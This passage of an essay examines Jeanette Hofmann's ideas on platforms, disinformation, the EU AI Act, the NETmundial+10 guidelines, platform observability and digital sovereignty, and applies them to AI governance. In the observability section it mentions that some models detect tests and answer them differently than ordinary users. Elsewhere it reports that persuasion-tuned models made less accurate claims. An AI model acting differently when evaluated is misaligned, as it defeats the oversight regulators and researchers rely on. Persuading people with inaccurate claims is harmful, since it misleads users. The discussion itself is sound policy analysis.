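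Hofmann considers it unproven that the platforms make people extreme. Recommendation algorithms reportedly account for about 70 per cent of the videos people click on YouTube, so they clearly have influence. But researchers have struggled to separate users who became radical because of a recommended video from users who chose it because they already held radical views. It is also unclear whether social media spread extreme opinions or mainly make them more visible. Against the idea of "echo chambers", in which people supposedly hear only their own side, she cites surveys in which heavy users of social media encountered a wider range of opinions than people who relied on a single newspaper or television channel.

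She therefore sees the cause as a combination of political actors who want to damage democracy, platforms that select content for its expected popularity, and the declining influence of the older mass media, which had rarely questioned democracy itself. She adds that people tend to idealise those media, which critics used to attack as gatekeepers.

Hofmann wrote this a year before the release of ChatGPT, and chatbots have since made one part of the question easier to test. Researchers can randomly assign people to talk with a persuasive model, which avoids the problem that users normally choose their own content. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. In three experiments using 19 AI models, almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with a model, and the researchers measured how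 much their opinions changed.

The models changed people's minds, and how much depended mostly on how developers had trained them and what instructions users had given them. Extra training for persuasion increased a model's persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual made much less difference. The most persuasive models packed their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

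These results support Hofmann's claim that the technology has no fixed political effect, since the same model became more or less persuasive depending on its training. They also weaken the popular idea that psychological profiles are the key to manipulation. But they show that an AI system had a direct causal effect on political opinion, which researchers had found hard to establish for social media. Hofmann prefers constellations to causes as explanations, but her perspective should allow for such an effect. The experiments do not show that chatbots have changed an election, because the participants were recruited to have these conversations and, outside a study, people can ignore a chatbot or hear the other side an hour later.

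### Who uses the possibilities

The hardest objection to Hofmann's view concerns power. In *Demokratie im Zeitalter von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, Mein (2025) criticises the early hopes for the internet using almost the same phrase as Hofmann. He argues that what people celebrated as a new space of possibilities for debate has become, under the platform economy, a subtle and largely invisible infrastructure for steering them, which makes older propaganda look crude.

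Hofmann's own example of an online newspaper supports the objection. Reading a printed paper leaves no trace, but when someone reads an article online, software can record where they are, how long they stay and what they read next. Companies can use the resulting profile to select what that person sees in future. Hofmann says that digital technology makes this possible but does not compel anyone to do it. That is true of the companies, but readers usually have to accept tracking that someone else has already decided on if they want to read the article.

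Hofmann acknowledges this inequality, writing that people give technology its character "to differing degrees". In the same paper she says that no other industry reaches so deeply into social life as the platforms do, and that their power over opinion goes well beyond that of the old gatekeepers. *Mediated democracy* ends its analysis with companies that profit from political activity and control the infrastructure it needs. But her theory lacks a way to tell when a possibility is no longer realistic. Computer scientists who disliked the telephone companies' plans could build a rival network, whereas most people who dislike how a company has trained its chatbot can at best switch to another company's.

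She proposes putting platforms' power at the service of democracy, as Germany tries to do with broadcasting. She recommends supervision independent of the government, legal rules that encourage a variety of platforms, and possibly "platform councils" representing social groups. All of this would require far better access to the companies' data, since outsiders know too little about how platforms organize public communication.

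## Regulating AI in Europe and the lessons of the internet

Hofmann has said far less about the EU's AI Act than about platforms. Her institute, HIIG, refers journalists who ask about the Act to the lawyer Matthias Kettemann and lists Hofmann as an expert on disinformation. In their 2024 chapter, Hofmann and Iglesias Keller treat the Act as a sign that democracies can still influence machine learning. In her other public comments on AI, Hofmann mostly argues that people blame the technology for problems that begin in politics.

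### Her comments on AI and disinformation

In May 2024 Hofmann appeared in three sessions at re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society. One was a conversation about "responsible AI" with Pandu Nayak, Google's chief scientist for search, which the organisers announced as a critical discussion of generative AI, the future of search and the reliability of information. In her own talk, according to the conference programme, she objected to discussing disinformation mainly as a problem of social networks and AI, because this portrays everyone as a potential victim of algorithmic manipulation. She proposed treating it as political action and as a symptom of democratic decline.

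She repeated the argument in Frankfurt in the summer of 2025, at an event held by Hesse's media regulator. The regulator's announcement, Medienanstalt Hessen's *Demokratische Regression und die Frage, wer die Macht hat* (2025), quotes her as saying that the debate on disinformation took a wrong turn early on. In her view, disinformation always rests on a lie and stays outside the mainstream, so people who spread it show where they stand politically. A news agency report of the talk, epd's *Internetexpertin* (2025), adds that she thinks people underestimate the political agenda behind it. She pointed out that politicians spread disinformation and traditional media pick it up, and gave the example of Donald Trump's claim that migrants in Springfield were eating cats and dogs. Trump made that claim in a televised debate, which reached millions of people without a recommendation algorithm or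 a language model.

In mid-2026 Hofmann discussed deepfakes on the Berlin radio station radioeins. According to HIIG, the question was whether synthetic media are always meant to deceive or can have legitimate uses.

Hofmann did not apply her argument to the AI Act, but it bears on Article 50, which requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the material is artificial, with lighter duties for art and satire. If disinformation is a political strategy, such labels will do little about the motive for it, and they don't cover a false claim that a politician says aloud. They can still help a viewer who wants to know whether a video is real. Her argument is weaker as a reason to worry less about AI, since disinformation can be a symptom of democratic decline and also speed it up, and convincing fakes that are easy to make help the political actors she wants people to watch.

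### The AI Act as a search for rules

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as selecting job applicants or deciding on welfare benefits. The Commission's draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, such as writing text and answering questions. Parliament and the member states added these rules during the negotiations, and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made them a main point of dispute.

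The Act applies in stages. As Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act* explains, the chapter on general-purpose models took effect in the summer of 2025. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. Germany missed the deadline because its governing coalition had collapsed in late 2024. The implementing bill was before the Bundestag in March 2026, when the federal data protection commissioner (BfDI, 2026) commented on how the new market surveillance would fit with existing data protection supervision. The high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late.

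This history resembles the search that Hofmann described in her 2005 work on the internet. One might infer from that work that AI rules will also emerge through trial and revision, but she has not called the AI Act a search.

The inference holds for the way the Act has developed, since lawmakers had to add a chapter for a technology they had not planned for. It holds less well for the starting point. The search for workable internet rules began without state regulation, whereas the EU passed a binding law early and is now looking for workable rules within it. Revision also has different consequences under a binding law. Network administrators could ignore the result when the IETF's engineers revised a proposed standard, but when the EU postpones a legal duty, the people it was meant to protect have to wait, whether or not they agreed.

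The German bill gives the central supervisory role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the agency that already regulates telecommunications and energy networks. In the terms of Hofmann's work with Haunss on policy fields, this would be subsumption. The AI Act, however, has special rules and a new European AI Office, which points towards a field of its own. So far, the EU and Germany have differed on whether AI is a distinct subject.

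### Building inclusion into the procedure

Hofmann's most direct work on procedure in recent years was for NETmundial+10, a meeting in São Paulo in April 2024, ten years after the first NETmundial. The Weizenbaum Institute lists her as co-chair of the meeting's High-Level Executive Committee. Three weeks later she presented the outcome to RIPE, a forum of network operators.

In her slides for that talk, *NETmundial+10*, Hofmann (2024) describes the preparations. A group settled the scope in 2023, and in January 2024 the Brazilian internet steering committee, CGI, called for concrete proposals on how to develop the multistakeholder approach. A public consultation followed in March, and the organisers had a preliminary text ready in April. According to the non-binding final statement, NETmundial+10 (2024), the organisers received 154 written contributions. More than 700 people then took part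 over two days, in São Paulo or online.

Its main product is the São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines, a set of 13 guidelines with a sequence of steps for running a process. The participants wanted people to use them in two ways, to design new processes and to assess existing ones that are multistakeholder "only by their name". Several address problems that Hofmann had described in her work on the multistakeholder model as a fiction:

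- **Unequal power.** Organisers should take account of it and give weaker participants the information, resources and skills they need.
- **Fixed categories.** Organisers should identify participants flexibly and include individuals and communities whom a decision affects. Nobody should be shut out because of an outdated classification.
- **Unexplained decisions.** After consulting on a draft, organisers should report how they considered the comments and give their reasons.
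- **Deadlock.** A process needs a way to resolve conflicts so that it can reach decisions.

The requirement to give reasons is the most useful of these because outsiders can check whether organisers met it. It would apply to the advice that ICANN's staff give its board, for instance. Other guidelines are too vague to check. For example, an organiser can claim to have been "mindful of power asymmetries" after paying for a few plane tickets. The participants acknowledged that the 2014 principles had still not been fully put into practice, and left developing measures for a later discussion. They asked the Internet Governance Forum to act as caretaker of the guidelines and keep developing them.

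Like the IETF documents Hofmann edited, the text records what a large group could accept, and she may not agree with every line. In her slides for network operators, she picked out the guidelines on unequal power, on human rights and the rule of law, and on identifying everyone affected. She also stressed that the scope had widened from internet governance to "Internet governance and digital policy processes", and that the guidelines were meant for negotiations between governments too.

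This wider scope includes AI, which the statement lists among the new technologies that bring opportunities and challenges. The statement recommends the 2014 process principles for "existing and emerging digital policy challenges". Hofmann's slides do not mention AI. She therefore helped to formulate a lesson for digital policy in general, that inclusion has to be part of the procedure, and its use for AI regulation follows from the statement she co-chaired.

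The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is a good test case. Companies can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it between the autumn of 2024 and July 2025 with almost 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere, so the process was very inclusive in terms of numbers. But participants had only two weeks to comment on the first draft, which is easier for a company with a legal department than for a small charity. The companies that develop the models were also invited to separate workshops with the chairs. This was practical, since these companies know the technology and have to carry out the measures. Under the São Paulo guidelines, though, the organisers would have to offset this advantage, for example by paying smaller groups for their time and publishing what changed after each workshop.

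### Observing models over time

Hofmann herself has stated the third lesson, that disclosure is not enough, although she was writing about platforms. In *Towards Platform Observability* (2020), she and the media scholar Bernhard Rieder criticise the popular image of the algorithm as a black box that a regulator only has to open. A platform's behaviour comes from the interaction of software, data, company decisions and millions of users. Someone who read the code of a recommendation system would still not know what it recommends to whom, because much of that depends on what the system has learned from users. The system may also have changed by the time they finished reading.

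Rieder and Hofmann propose "observability" instead, which concerns the conditions under which people outside a company can study what its platform does. They set out three principles:

1. Regulators and researchers should widen their view beyond individual violations and single algorithms, to the effects of platforms on society and the public interest.
2. They should observe how platforms behave over time, because a single inspection captures only one moment.
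3. Society should build up the capacity to produce this knowledge jointly. Access for a few selected experts is too little, since journalists, civil society groups and academic researchers notice different things and can check each other's findings.

The principles carry over to AI models quite well, though this is an inference. Suppose people want to know whether a chatbot treats political parties fairly before an election. Its developer can publish a document about the model's training and the tests it passed. An observer would instead ask the chatbot the same questions every week, in several languages and many times each, because the answers vary by chance. The observer would record when the answers changed and publish the questions and results so that others could repeat the test. To find out why the answers changed, observers would also need the developer to announce each update and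 keep older versions available.

Chatbots are harder to observe than platforms in one respect, because conversations with them are private, while researchers can collect public posts and videos from platforms. Test questions show what a model can say, but its social effects depend on what people actually ask it and what they do with the answers. Some models can also detect tests, so their answers to test questions may differ from those ordinary users get. The first principle would therefore require some access to real conversations, which would put users' privacy at risk unless an independent body controlled the data and released only summaries.

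The AI Act partly meets Rieder and Hofmann's principles. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and the AI Office can carry out its own model evaluations. These duties are continuing, which fits the second principle. The Act does less for the third, because most of the information goes to the authorities. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from very large platforms, but the AI Act has no equivalent right for people studying AI models. A legislator who took the principles seriously would probably start by adding one.

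### Whose digital sovereignty

Digital sovereignty is the contested aim that a state, a region or its citizens should be able to make decisions about the digital technology they depend on. Hofmann's position on it is much harder to establish than her position on governance. The best-known article on the concept from her Berlin research environment is by Julia Pohle and Thorsten Thiel, so it would be wrong to treat it as a statement of her views.

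Hofmann opened her RIPE slides with a quotation about sovereignty from the speech that Dilma Rousseff, then president of Brazil, gave at the United Nations in 2013, after the disclosures about American surveillance. Rousseff said that without respect for sovereignty there was "no basis for the relationship among nations". In the same passage, she described the right to privacy as a condition of free expression and democracy. Sovereignty in this sense protects a country and its citizens from spying by another state. Hofmann used the passage to explain why the first NETmundial took place, so her own view of Rousseff's position is not clear from it.

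France and Germany are concerned with a different problem, reliance on foreign suppliers. They published a joint definition of digital sovereignty at the start of the VivaTech 2026 trade fair in Paris, following a summit in Berlin in November 2025. *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (2026), the announcement by Germany's digital ministry (BMDS), states that the aim is to reduce technological dependencies and support sovereign solutions from Europe, which is partly industrial policy.

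Hofmann's earlier work suggests a question about this aim: who gets to decide once the supplier is European? The national telephone administrations of the 1970s and 1980s were fully sovereign, yet networks such as Minitel and BTX gave their users little say. A European AI company could likewise reduce dependence on the United States and China without giving its users more say. Under the distinction Hofmann and Iglesias Keller take from Habermas, public autonomy depends on whether citizens can take part in the decision, which a European headquarters does not guarantee.

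Openness to foreign technology may also have a drawback, because a country that relies on a foreign company's AI model can lose access to it or have to accept a sudden change in its terms. Still, European governments backed X.25, which lost to the internet's more open design, and that should make governments careful about choosing a technology because it is domestic. Public money for models that anyone can inspect and run would serve both openness and independence better than money for a closed European product.

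### How far the internet is a guide

All these lessons assume that AI is enough like the internet for the internet's history to be useful. NETmundial+10 makes a general case for this assumption. Its participants argue that no group can handle the challenges of digital technology alone, and that separate negotiations on the same subject can produce conflicting rules and are hard for people from poorer countries to follow. Both points apply to AI, which companies develop in a few countries and sell in most others.

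The obvious reply is that the internet's engineers had to cooperate and AI companies don't. A network is useless to someone who cannot connect to it, so everyone needed the same protocol and a single root for domain names, the master list from which all other names follow. An AI company can train and sell a model without agreeing on anything with its competitors.

| Shared arrangement | What happens to someone who ignores it |
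|---|---|
| The Internet Protocol | Their machines cannot reach the rest of the network |
| The single root of domain names | Most other people's machines cannot find their names |
| A common protocol linking AI agents to other software | Their agent cannot use software that relies on the protocol |
| A website's stated wishes about AI training | They can usually still collect the pages |
| Safety tests before a model's release | Their model works as before |

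In the first three cases, people have a selfish reason to comply, so something like the IETF's voluntary method can work. AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other programs, have already created a need for common protocols. Competing companies adopted the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect models to tools and data, for much the same reason that network administrators once adopted each other's standards.

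The fourth case shows the limits of that method even within the internet's own institutions. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group on a standard way for websites to state whether AI developers may use their content. Engineers can agree on the format, but a developer who ignores a website's wishes stays connected to the internet and gains more training data. Safety tests have the same weakness because they take time and money and mostly benefit other people. Rules like these need a law or some other pressure behind them.

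ICANN could make the companies that sell domain names accept its 1999 procedure for trademark disputes because a company outside the shared root would have had little to sell. The closest equivalent in AI regulation is control over access to a large market, which the EU uses when it applies the AI Act to any company that offers a model there. This gives the EU less power over companies than ICANN had, because a company can stay out of the EU market. In 2024, Meta withheld from the EU a model that could process images, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment.

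Hofmann's research complicates the contrast, because the need to cooperate did not come simply from the nature of computer networks. The telephone companies' plan for central national networks could have prevailed. The internet's shared standards became compulsory in practice only after enough people had chosen them, and public money and political decisions had helped them spread. Governments could try to create similar pressures in AI, for instance by buying only systems that outside researchers can test and that let customers switch suppliers. Companies that wanted public contracts would then have a reason to agree on how to make testing and switching possible.
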